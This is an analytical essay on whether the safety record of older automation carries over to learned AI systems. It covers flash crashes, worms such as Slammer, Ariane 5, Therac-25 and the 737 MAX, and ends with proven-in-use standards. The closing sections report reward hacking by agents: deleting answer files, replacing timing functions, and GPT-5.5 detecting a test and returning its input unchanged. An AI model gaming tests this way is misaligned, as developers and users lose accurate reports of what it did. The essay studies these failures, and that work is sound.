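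All of these losses had limits, and none of the limits depended on anyone understanding why the bot traded as it did. Buyers returned once prices looked absurdly low, exchanges could stop trading, and a firm that loses enough money has to stop too.

It is much harder to say how often bots fail, because nobody knows how much they trade. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of US share volume in 2019. Estimates for high-frequency traders, the fastest kind, range from 26% to 61% of the market between 2006 and 2018, depending on the year, the source and the definition. Germany's Xetra exchange introduced a marker for orders that came from automated programs, but US markets had no equivalent when Braun and colleagues published *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018). Even a perfect volume figure wouldn't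 give the number of system-years or a failure rate per bot, because one bot can trade as much as a thousand others.

Counting bots one by one may not make sense. *Human-machine social systems* (2024) argues that simple artificial agents can produce harmful results when they are numerous and depend on one another. That fits what investigators found after the 2010 crash and after a sudden swing in US government bonds on October 15, 2014. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts that the interaction of algorithms made it hard to isolate any one trader's part, and that the official report on 2014 found no clear single cause. If crashes come from interactions, exposure should be measured for the whole market. For the US stock market, that means perhaps twenty years of mostly automated trading rather than millions of bot-years.

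### Crashes that last less than two seconds

Most sudden price jumps are too short for anyone to notice. After the 2010 crash, the data firm Nanex searched trading records for what it called mini flash crashes. In these, a share's price rises or falls by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, with at least ten price changes in that direction and none in the other.

Johnson and colleagues, working with Nanex's founder, counted 18,520 of these price jumps between 2006 and 2011 in a 2013 study. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* adds that about a dozen a day were still happening in the US stock market some years later, and that many traders had stopped tracking them. Johnson and colleagues thought the whole market was changing abruptly from a mix of people and machines to an all-machine phase in which extreme events are common. They suspected a link to the slower breakdown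 of the financial system in those years, since the ten most affected companies were major international banks. They also rejected the idea that a badly designed rule alone explained the jumps.

Golub and colleagues think a badly designed rule caused the mini flash crashes. US regulations protect only the best price displayed at each exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B each show a buyer for 100 shares at $20.00. Below that, A has only a few buyers, scattered down to $19.50, while B has buyers for thousands of shares at $19.99. Someone who wants to sell 5,000 shares at once can use an "intermarket sweep order", which sells 100 shares at $20.00 on each exchange, as the rule requires, and then sends the other 4,800 to A. The price at A collapses, even though B's buyers would have paid $19.99.

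They examined 5,140 mini flash crashes from four of the most volatile months between 2006 and 2011. The average crash lasted 413 milliseconds and moved the price by 2.45% over about 19 trades. Sweep orders started 67.85% of them. In another 4.64%, an exchange automatically sent part of an order elsewhere to satisfy the rule and then filled the rest at bad prices. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, which is a cost to anyone who trades, stayed wider after the crashes, averaging 0.58% in the minute after a crash compared with 0.24% in the minute before.

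The two explanations overlap. Golub and colleagues could not classify the remaining 27.51% of the crashes, and a crash that began with a certain type of order might have happened without it. They also think high-frequency traders probably set off most of the crashes, because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders and the events are so fast. If so, the rule makes these crashes possible and fast machines trigger them. It still matters which is more to blame, because regulators can ban an order type, as Golub and colleagues suggest, but a market-wide change caused by machines would be much harder to reverse.

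Henrichs and colleagues conclude from newer data that such events have a more ordinary main cause, a momentary shortage of orders, which people can create as easily as machines can. The biggest jumps tended to occur when few shares had changed hands, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before the event began. Their data don't identify who traded, however, so the comparison between people and machines is an inference. They found 526 events among 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The rise is less dramatic than it looks, because 492 of the 2021 events happened on one day, January 28, during a wave of forced buying by investors who had bet on falling prices. Of those, 444 were in American Airlines shares.

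Thousands of these events stayed small, each affecting a single stock. That is decent evidence that very fast price jumps don't usually spread, at least when the bots involved follow fixed rules.

### Worms

SQL Slammer, which spread on January 25, 2003, is the best-measured of the three best-known worms. It was only 376 bytes long. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, took it apart and found a very short loop:

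1. Pick an internet address at random.
2. Send it one small packet of data containing the whole worm.
3. If the machine there runs an unpatched version of Microsoft's SQL Server database software, the packet overflows a part of its memory and the machine starts running the worm.
4. Go back to the beginning without waiting for a reply. The new copy does the same.

Slammer spread fast because it didn't have to wait for replies. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each address and spent most of its time waiting for answers. Slammer could send packets as quickly as the network would carry them, up to 26,000 a second from one machine. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, puts its doubling time in the first minute at 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red.

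The Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. It contained no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic overloaded networks, led to canceled flights, and took down some Bank of America cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington.

Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many machines didn't have it. Within an hour many sites were filtering out the worm's packets. This relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. The defenders were also lucky that Slammer used a channel that carries little important traffic, so blocking it disrupted little. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had used the channel for web pages, the filter might have done more damage than the worm.

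Slammer's author also made two errors in the code that generated random numbers, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. But the copies started from different numbers and together covered nearly all of it, so the errors mainly made the infected machines harder to count. Slammer slowed down because its copies competed for the same bandwidth. The victims recovered fairly easily, and ScienceBlog reported that the machines were only temporarily out of service.

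In November 1988, the graduate student Robert Morris released a worm with a more damaging flaw. It got into Unix machines through several software holes and weak passwords, and although it checked whether a machine already had a copy, one time in seven it installed another anyway. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. Administrators disconnected their networks and shared fixes over the next few days. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, was a guess.

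NotPetya, a worm released in June 2017, was built to scramble disks beyond recovery. According to the US and British governments, the Russian military hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Inside a company's network, it spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows and by stealing passwords. Microsoft had patched the flaw three months earlier, but patched machines were still vulnerable to stolen passwords, so a single unpatched machine could expose a whole network. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. It might have been higher if NotPetya had searched the whole internet for machines to infect, as Slammer did, instead of mostly spreading within networks it had already entered.

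*This record shows large losses short of catastrophe, which is not the same as safety.* Patches and filters helped limit the losses, and they would also work against a new worm. But the losses also depended on what a worm's author happened to write. Slammer's author could have added a few lines that wiped disks, and Moore and colleagues thought that a malicious payload or a more common flaw would probably have made the effects far worse. By the relevance test, a programmer's restraint is a poor reason to expect the next worm to be mild.

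The exposure behind this record is even less clear than for trading bots. Nobody knows how many worms people have released, and the known ones are mostly those that were easy to notice. Moore and colleagues estimate that if Slammer had stopped sending packets after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. A quiet worm that did no visible harm, or hasn't done any yet, would be missing from the record.

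### When speed is dangerous

We can learn more from the old record about speed than about the other three features that might set learned systems apart, because speed varied so much. The Slammer worm doubled about 260 times as fast as Code Red, and neither caused a catastrophe. Trading went from human pace to milliseconds. Anyone who thinks speed alone makes new systems dangerous has to explain why faster automation didn't cause a catastrophe in the past.

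Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that few real-world tasks require superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they write that people are good at building "tightly scoped automated tools" to do the fast parts while keeping control of the overall system. Autopilots fit this description well, since the computer makes constant small corrections and the crew decides where to go. Trading firms' checks on their orders fit it too.

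When the Slammer worm spread in 2003, the attacker had a fast tool and the defenders relied mostly on people, who needed about an hour to respond. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against worms would have to be automatic. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people can build such tools, but a tool only helps if somebody has built it and switched it on before the emergency.

Speed matters when harm spreads faster than the slowest safeguard that has to respond. A patch that is already installed works equally well against slow and fast worms, but a filter that an administrator still has to write and install can only block infections that happen after it is in place.

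Here is an example with simplified numbers. A worm can infect 75,000 machines. Defenders notice it when it has reached 1,000, and after some response time they switch on a filter that stops all further spread. If the worm keeps doubling at a constant rate until then, the number of machines it reaches is

1,000 × 2^(response time ÷ doubling time), up to a maximum of 75,000.

| Doubling time | Response time | Machines reached |
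|---|---|---|
| 37 minutes, like Code Red | 1 hour | about 3,100 |
| 8.5 seconds, like Slammer | 1 hour | all 75,000 |
| 8.5 seconds, like Slammer | 10 seconds | about 2,300 |

Defenders who take an hour to respond are quick enough against the slow worm. The fast worm reaches every machine 53 seconds after they notice it, so cutting their response time to half an hour would not help. The real Slammer took some minutes longer because it clogged the networks, but an hour was still too slow. With an automatic filter that responds in ten seconds, the fast worm infects fewer machines than the slow one does when people have to respond. But such a filter has to act without anyone's approval, and it will sometimes block legitimate traffic.

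This also explains why the fastest events weren't the worst ones. A mini flash crash is over in about half a second, before any person can react, but it usually involves only one company's shares and not much money. Flight 447 fell for about three and a half minutes, which is extremely slow for a computer but was too short for the confused crew who had to act as the safeguard.

The firm with the trading agent can therefore handle the problem of speed alone fairly easily. It needs a check that runs on every order before it goes out, rather than a manager who reads a report in the evening. A fixed limit on order size works just as well at a million orders a second as at one. But if the agent's search for profit turned up harmful orders just under the limit, its speed would let it place thousands of them before anyone noticed the pattern.

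The record of past automation includes many fast machines but very few that were also inventive. The ratings below are rough judgments about typical systems, and there are exceptions. For example, some trading bots update their estimates during the day or try to detect other traders' large orders. Learned systems also vary, and AlphaGo, for instance, did not adapt while in use.

| System | Speed | Open-ended search | Adaptivity | Strategic competence |
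|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Medium: constant small corrections, but dangers usually develop over seconds or minutes | None: fixed control laws | Almost none: gains come from a fixed table | None |
| Trading bot | Very high: milliseconds | Low: fixed quoting or execution rules | Low: estimates change, rules mostly don't | Low: some bots predict other traders, but not overseers |
| Worm | High to very high: doubling times from 37 minutes to 8.5 seconds | Low: random targets, but a fixed set of exploits | Almost none | None in the program itself |
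| Learned superhuman optimizer | Often very high | None to high, depending on the actions open to it | None if its weights are fixed, otherwise possibly high | Possibly high |
| **Did the old record sample this feature?** | **Yes, over a wide range** | **Hardly** | **Hardly** | **Hardly** |

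## Checking whether the old safeguards still apply

Between 2008 and 2010, Andy Loebl, working for the US nuclear regulator, had to judge a claim much like the argument from past automation. A US company and its partner wanted to put their software in new nuclear reactors. Loebl (2013) recalls in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* that they argued the software was suitable because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

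Safety engineers have written rules, most of them older than modern AI, for using software's past record as evidence that it is safe. A good record can count, but the people relying on it have to show that the software will do the same job in much the same conditions.

### When a record counts

IEC 61508 is an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each function has a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. A function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. Suppliers normally reach a level by following prescribed methods of design and testing. A supplier that didn't use those methods can sometimes argue that a component is "proven in use".

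The equipment maker Omron (2025) reprints the IEC's explanation of what this takes. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones, or sufficiently close. If they differ in any way, the supplier must show through analysis and testing that hidden design faults are still unlikely enough. The supplier also needs enough operating experience to support the claimed failure rate. Assessors must consider how complex and novel the component is and what would happen if it failed. Even with a perfect record, the supplier must still meet separate requirements on the hardware's architecture and on how the system behaves after it detects a fault.

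IEC 61511, a related standard for refineries and chemical plants, uses the term "prior use". EEMUA's *Prior use*, an industry definition, calls for verifiable experience from "very similar applications". In the standard's first edition, the IEC (2003) also told users of programmable devices to identify the features they weren't using and show that these were unlikely to endanger the safety function.

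The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the documentation needed: hours in use, a record of firmware revisions, evidence that the application is "clearly comparable", and a formal system for collecting failures that separates dangerous ones from safe ones. Without such a system, a record may show no failures only because nobody wrote them down. Trading bots as a class would fail at this stage because nobody has counted their system-years, though a single firm's record of its own bot might pass.

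The IEC (2016) added a stricter specification for existing software, IEC TS 61508-3-1, which covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2. The supplier must document the combinations of inputs, sequences of operations and timings that will occur in the new use. Those combinations must have occurred in the old use *with the same relative frequency*. The hardware and the pattern of demands must also be identical. Even if these conditions are met, the software may behave differently on the same inputs because of hidden internal states, according to a note in the specification.

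The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, who worked on a German proposal for the new rules, uses an invented case in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013) to explain why the rule about frequency is needed. A temperature sensor has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The plants that use it rarely get extremely hot, and when they do, they shut down and the sensor's software restarts. A new customer's plant gets that hot for a few hours every day, which is still within the sensor's specified range. The supplier has also switched to newer support chips, which work the same way but report more errors in harsh conditions.

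Four error reports now sometimes arrive at once. The software can log this twice, but it crashes the third time. The sensor fails about once every two weeks, while SIL 1 allows roughly one dangerous failure in ten years.

The software had not changed. Shutdowns at the old plants had cleared its log before it could fill up, but nobody had recognized that they protected the sensor. Ladkin blames the wording of the rule at the time, which required only "sufficiently similar" use. An assessor could accept the new plant because every temperature was within the specification.

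People may rarely be able to satisfy the stricter rule. In a 2013 discussion titled *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard called it "pretty tricky" to show that two environments are the same, and doubted whether anyone could claim anything at all if the environments were different.

### Ariane 5

Ariane 5's first flight, on June 4, 1996, lasted about 40 seconds. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, which measured its orientation and movement. The main computer used their data to steer the engine nozzles. The software that failed in these systems was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

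The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) and a summary in SIAM News, *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*, make it possible to follow the failure step by step:

1. A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running after liftoff, as it did on Ariane 4. Its results had no use in flight.
2. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767.
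3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after liftoff, the number was too big to convert.
4. The conversion had no protection against this error, and the specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit stopped first. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.
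6. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow and began to break up. This triggered its self-destruct system.

The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right for Ariane 4. Suppose, for illustration, that the number peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. Five times that is 50,000, far over the limit.

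The backup didn't help because two copies of the same program given the same inputs will usually fail together. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which seldom affect two units at once.

The routine was still running because earlier Ariane rockets had used it to let the crew restart a countdown stopped late, without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used it that way once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the routine, but the Board presumed that the project kept it because people hadn't wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. A rule about unused features, like the one the IEC later wrote for process plants, would at least have made someone ask what the routine might do in flight.

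The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the full simulations used software stand-ins for the units. The Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that "previous use on Ariane 4" had validated them. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. Afterward, in *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to run such tests and to switch off the alignment routine after liftoff.

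*The clean record depended on the environment.* Ariane 4 couldn't reach the dangerous value in its first 40 seconds of flight, so another thousand successful launches wouldn't have revealed the fault. This applies the variation test for choosing a reference class to a single number.

### Therac-25

Reused software can also fail in a familiar setting if designers remove a safeguard that had kept its faults from causing harm. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died from the effects. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account in 1993.

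The machine had two main modes. For electron therapy it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-ray therapy it used a beam about 100 times as strong, aimed at a metal target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

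An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of which came from older machines.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the software missed changes an operator made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) but probably received between 16,500 and 25,000, and died five months later.

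Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, then tried the same thing on the center's Therac-20 and found the same fault. Students learning to use the machine often entered data in odd ways, which blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt, and the fault had been just a nuisance until the Texas accidents.

So the Therac-20's record belonged to the software and the interlocks together. Anyone who counted only injured patients would have seen no sign of a problem. *The blown fuses were the evidence, and a log of them might have warned AECL before it removed the hardware.*

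AECL's 1983 safety analysis shows how much the company trusted the software. AECL excluded any remaining programming errors from the analysis, reasoning that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It estimated a 1 in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy.

Correcting the Texas fault would not have been enough, because the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, involved a different one. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a setup routine, and on those passes the software skipped a check of the turntable's position. The eventual fixes included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. A safeguard like this works even against faults that nobody has found yet, so removing one is a serious change.

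### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 had a long service record. For decades, an automatic function called speed trim had made small adjustments to its stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail. The 737 MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer to bring the nose down.

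Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds. A slow approach to a stall doesn't produce a high g-force, so Boeing dropped that condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect.

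| | Early design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Signals needed | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack, from one sensor |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Flight conditions | High speed | High and low speed |

Each change had an engineering reason, but together they removed two protections. In the early design, a faulty angle sensor would not have triggered MCAS in ordinary level flight because the g-force would have been normal, but in the final design a single faulty sensor was enough. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, so repeated activations could add up to much more than 2.5 degrees of movement.

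Boeing removed a third protection. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any automatic nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this interruption for MCAS.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a replacement sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. On each flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor.

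MCAS fits the pattern less neatly than the other two cases because it had no long service record of its own on airliners. Boeing relied on the reputation of the older trim function and on assumptions about how pilots would react. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) cites notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting where staff discussed describing MCAS as an addition to speed trim, because calling it a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots would handle an unwanted activation, but had not simulated the sensor failure behind it, which would also set off several other warnings.

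This may be the most useful of the three cases for the debate over narrow AI. MCAS's task was about as narrow as a task can be and stayed that way throughout its design, but its authority grew. It could do more, and fewer conditions had to be met before it acted. A legal exemption based only on how narrow a system is would still have applied after that change.

### Doesn't reuse usually work?

One objection is that these cases are famous because they went wrong, while successful reuse doesn't lead to an inquiry. Engineers reuse code all the time, mostly without harm, and we can't estimate how often reuse fails from three disasters chosen from decades of engineering. Someone who sees continuity between old and new automation could add that the rules for reuse support their side, because collecting hours of use would be pointless if those hours carried no information.

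This is a good objection, and it rules out one lesson people sometimes draw from Ariane 5, that past performance is worthless as evidence about software. A contributor to *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* points out that statistical methods for using a record require the new inputs to be distributed like the old ones. In the contributor's view, the inputs on the two rockets didn't overlap at all, so Ariane 5 didn't meet a main condition of the methods and can't disprove them.

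It is hard to know beforehand which condition matters. Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4 in thousands of ways, nearly all harmless to this software. But in each of the three cases, somebody could have found the crucial difference before the accident. The Ariane partners had the new trajectory, Therac-20 operators had seen the blown fuses, and Boeing's engineers had made the changes to MCAS themselves. These cases support checking a record before using it, rather than throwing it away.

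Such checks can cost more than they are worth. An engineer on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls the eleven extra requirements for accepting an uncertified controller at SIL 2 based on prior use "absolutely insane" and beyond the ability of nearly all control system engineers. The episode also describes an offshore platform where the assessment was worth the cost. People who work with these rules every day seem to treat a safety record as real evidence that is usually too expensive to use properly. The argument from past automation relies on a record that nobody has checked in this way.

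### Rules for learned systems

For a long time, the rules excluded learned systems. The IEC's 2003 edition of the process-industry standard allowed a controller with a good record into SIL 2 applications only if, among other things, it used no artificial intelligence and no dynamic reconfiguration. The IEC replaced that edition in 2016, so the ban is evidence of how engineers thought at the time rather than current law.

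Recent guidance is more open to AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, identifies large potential benefits in nuclear plants, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance. But it finds that AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave, and that their decision-making is opaque. Both problems make hazards hard to find, and testing can only partly make up for this.

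This makes a proven-in-use claim difficult from the start, because the claim requires a description of what the software does. Investigators could find the unprotected conversion in Ariane's code and work out the exact value at which it would fail. A neural network may have similar limits, beyond which its outputs go badly wrong, but no line of code specifies them. An assessor can compare the old inputs with the new ones and still not know which differences the network is sensitive to.

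Adelard mostly assumes that a system finishes learning before it enters service. If a system keeps learning, the assessor would have to show that every possible change in its behavior is safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. Adelard recommends examining the whole system around the AI, including its operators, before concentrating on the AI component. That seems right given the Therac-25, whose software was dangerous mainly because AECL had removed the hardware interlocks used in earlier models.

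Developers who can't write a full specification often argue by comparison instead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes arguments that a new system is "no worse than baseline", where the baseline is an existing human or automated system. It notes that the baseline may never have been formally certified. Comparison shifts the argument from deduction toward statistics, so the argument can be no stronger than the baseline's own record.

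An earlier AI model can also serve as the baseline, but this adds the risk that the failure rate will gradually rise unnoticed. If a firm's tests can't detect a 5% rise in the failure rate, each new model could fail 5% more often than the last and still pass as no worse. After ten replacements, the failure rate could be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Comparing every model with the first would avoid this, if the first is still available and its job hasn't changed.

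Lee and colleagues also point out that when an application is built on another company's model, the supplier can update the model at any time, so the application's owner can't freeze the version they tested. Any hours of use before an update were therefore on a different version from the one now running.

### A checklist for replacing a trading bot

Suppose a firm has run the same rule-based quoting bot for six years without a serious loss and now wants to replace it with a trained agent that does the same job in the same market. The answers below are plausible, but a real firm would have to check them.

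| Question | Likely answer for the trained agent | What happens to the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same version? | No. Learned weights replace the written rules. | It gives no direct evidence about the agent's decisions. |
| Is the rest of the configuration the same? | Mostly. The servers and the connection to the exchange stay. | It still counts for those parts. |
| Are the inputs and demands the same? | Partly. The market is the same, but the agent may read more data and trade at times when the bot stood aside. | It counts only for conditions that the bot also met, about as often. |
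| Are the safeguards still there? | Some are. The bot's position limit was one of its own rules, so it disappears with the bot. | It doesn't count until the firm puts the limit somewhere else. |
| Is the authority the same? | Only if the firm keeps the same order types, order sizes and capital. | It says little about losses that the bot was unable to cause. |
| Did the firm record failures and near misses? | Perhaps only the losses. | It may hide faults that another safeguard caught. |

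The row on safeguards is the easiest to overlook. Staff may remember that the old system had a position limit but forget where it was enforced. If the limit was a line in the bot's code, deleting the bot also removes the limit, much as the Therac-25 left out the hardware interlocks of earlier models. The firm can easily fix this by enforcing the limit in separate software that the agent can't change.

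The firm's existing check on outgoing orders does well on most of these questions, since it is the same software on the same servers, with six years of good service. But the old bot may have sent it only three bad orders in that time, and a trained agent might trigger it hundreds of times a day. By the standard the IEC set for existing software in 2016, the check isn't proven for that pattern of demands.

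The firm could first feed the agent recorded market data, including the worst days, while blocking its orders. This would be equivalent to the trajectory test that Ariane 5 never had. The replay wouldn't show how other traders would react to the agent's orders, because recorded prices can't change in response. To learn that, the firm has to let the agent trade with small amounts of money. It also has to start a new count of the agent's hours in service.

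## Checking for open-ended search

A rule-based quoting bot can trade for six years and try almost nothing new, because it sends only the kinds of orders its programmers wrote down. If some odd sequence of orders would crash an exchange's software, the bot will probably never send it. A trained agent is the product of a search, which can find that sequence even if no one has thought of it.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, does this in a fairly simple way, which *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function, and the system runs a loop:

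1. Propose small changes to the program.
2. Run each new version and score it.
3. Keep the changes that raise the score.
4. Repeat.

Reinforcement learning, the method behind most game-playing agents, adjusts a network's weights instead of rewriting a program. But it also tries many actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In both cases people decide how to score behavior but don't specify the behavior that the search finds.

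When a candidate scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. The standard example is the boat-racing program that kept circling. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gave points for hitting targets, not for progress toward the finish. The program's boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players. Circling was the better way to collect points, so the program hadn't malfunctioned.

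*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 such stories from people who evolve programs and designs on computers. Several involve GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving patches and scoring them by the tests they pass. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and then it and all its rivals got perfect scores.

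The collection can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions. Some of the surprises were good. In one case, researchers ran a search for ways a six-legged robot could walk without its feet touching the ground, which they thought was impossible, and the search found that the robot could flip over and walk on its elbows.

### Few actions, many effects

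The rules of Go fix the legal moves and exactly what each move does to the board. Other systems also have short lists of actions, but nobody has listed their possible effects.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. The agents could only move, grab objects and lock objects in place. Hiders earned a point if all of them stayed out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' score was the reverse. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

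The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes after about 25 million games. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million, the hiders learned to move the ramps far away and lock them. Baker and colleagues thought that would be the last stage. But after 380 million games, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then riding the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent push itself even when it wasn't standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

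Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a stranger case, because the search used physical effects that engineers normally design around. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson used a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit. Thompson started with 50 random strings, tested each on the real chip, bred the next 50 mainly from the better ones, and continued for 5,000 generations. The roughly 250,000 tests took two to three weeks.

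The final circuit worked perfectly and needed only 32 cells. Some of those cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors outside it. When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

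The bits set the wiring, and Thompson knew every wiring option. But he scored each design on a physical chip, so the search could use any behavior of the chip, including behavior that a circuit diagram leaves out.

### Search before release and search in service

The hide-and-seek agents did their searching during training. Once the weights are frozen, the network only produces an action for each situation, so the search ends but whatever it found remains. If a trading agent learned in a simulator that a burst of canceled orders moves prices in its favor, it may send such bursts on its first day in the market.

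Other systems also search while in use. AlphaGo compares many lines of play before each move, without changing its weights. A coding agent may write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else, perhaps hundreds of times, on a computer that other people depend on.

This difference matters to an assessor because developers can log a search in training and test the results before release, but a search in service may produce a new solution and carry it out before anyone sees it. A mistake in a simulator usually does no harm, but a coding agent that deletes files, as GenProg's candidate did, could delete a customer's files.

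### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Those cases are old and many involve toy problems, but newer studies find the same behavior in narrow systems. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) examined 15,247 training episodes from games, simulated robots and custom tasks, and sorted the hacks into six categories. Countermeasures made the hacks up to 54.6% less frequent in controlled tests, but were harder to use in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue". One of its examples is a drone that is rewarded for covering users with a signal, so it hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low.

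*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained only to write faster code for graphics chips. The model learned to move work into parallel queues that the timer didn't measure, and to shrink the task's settings so there was less work to do.

Some systems are hard to classify as narrow or general. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of hack from a general model that developers had trained further to write GPU kernels. Its new purpose was narrow, but it presumably kept much of what it had learned about programming, including how tests work. Anyone drafting a legal exemption for narrow AI would have to decide whether such a system qualifies.

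General models also game narrow tasks without that extra training. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another test of graphics-chip code, automatic checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents as exploits, or 14.5% of the total. In 3.3% of submissions, the agents had replaced the functions that timed their code. In an example from *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to speed up an operation that turns negative numbers into zero. Its code detected the test and returned the input unchanged, which gave the right answers because all the test numbers were positive. The reported speedup was 374 times.

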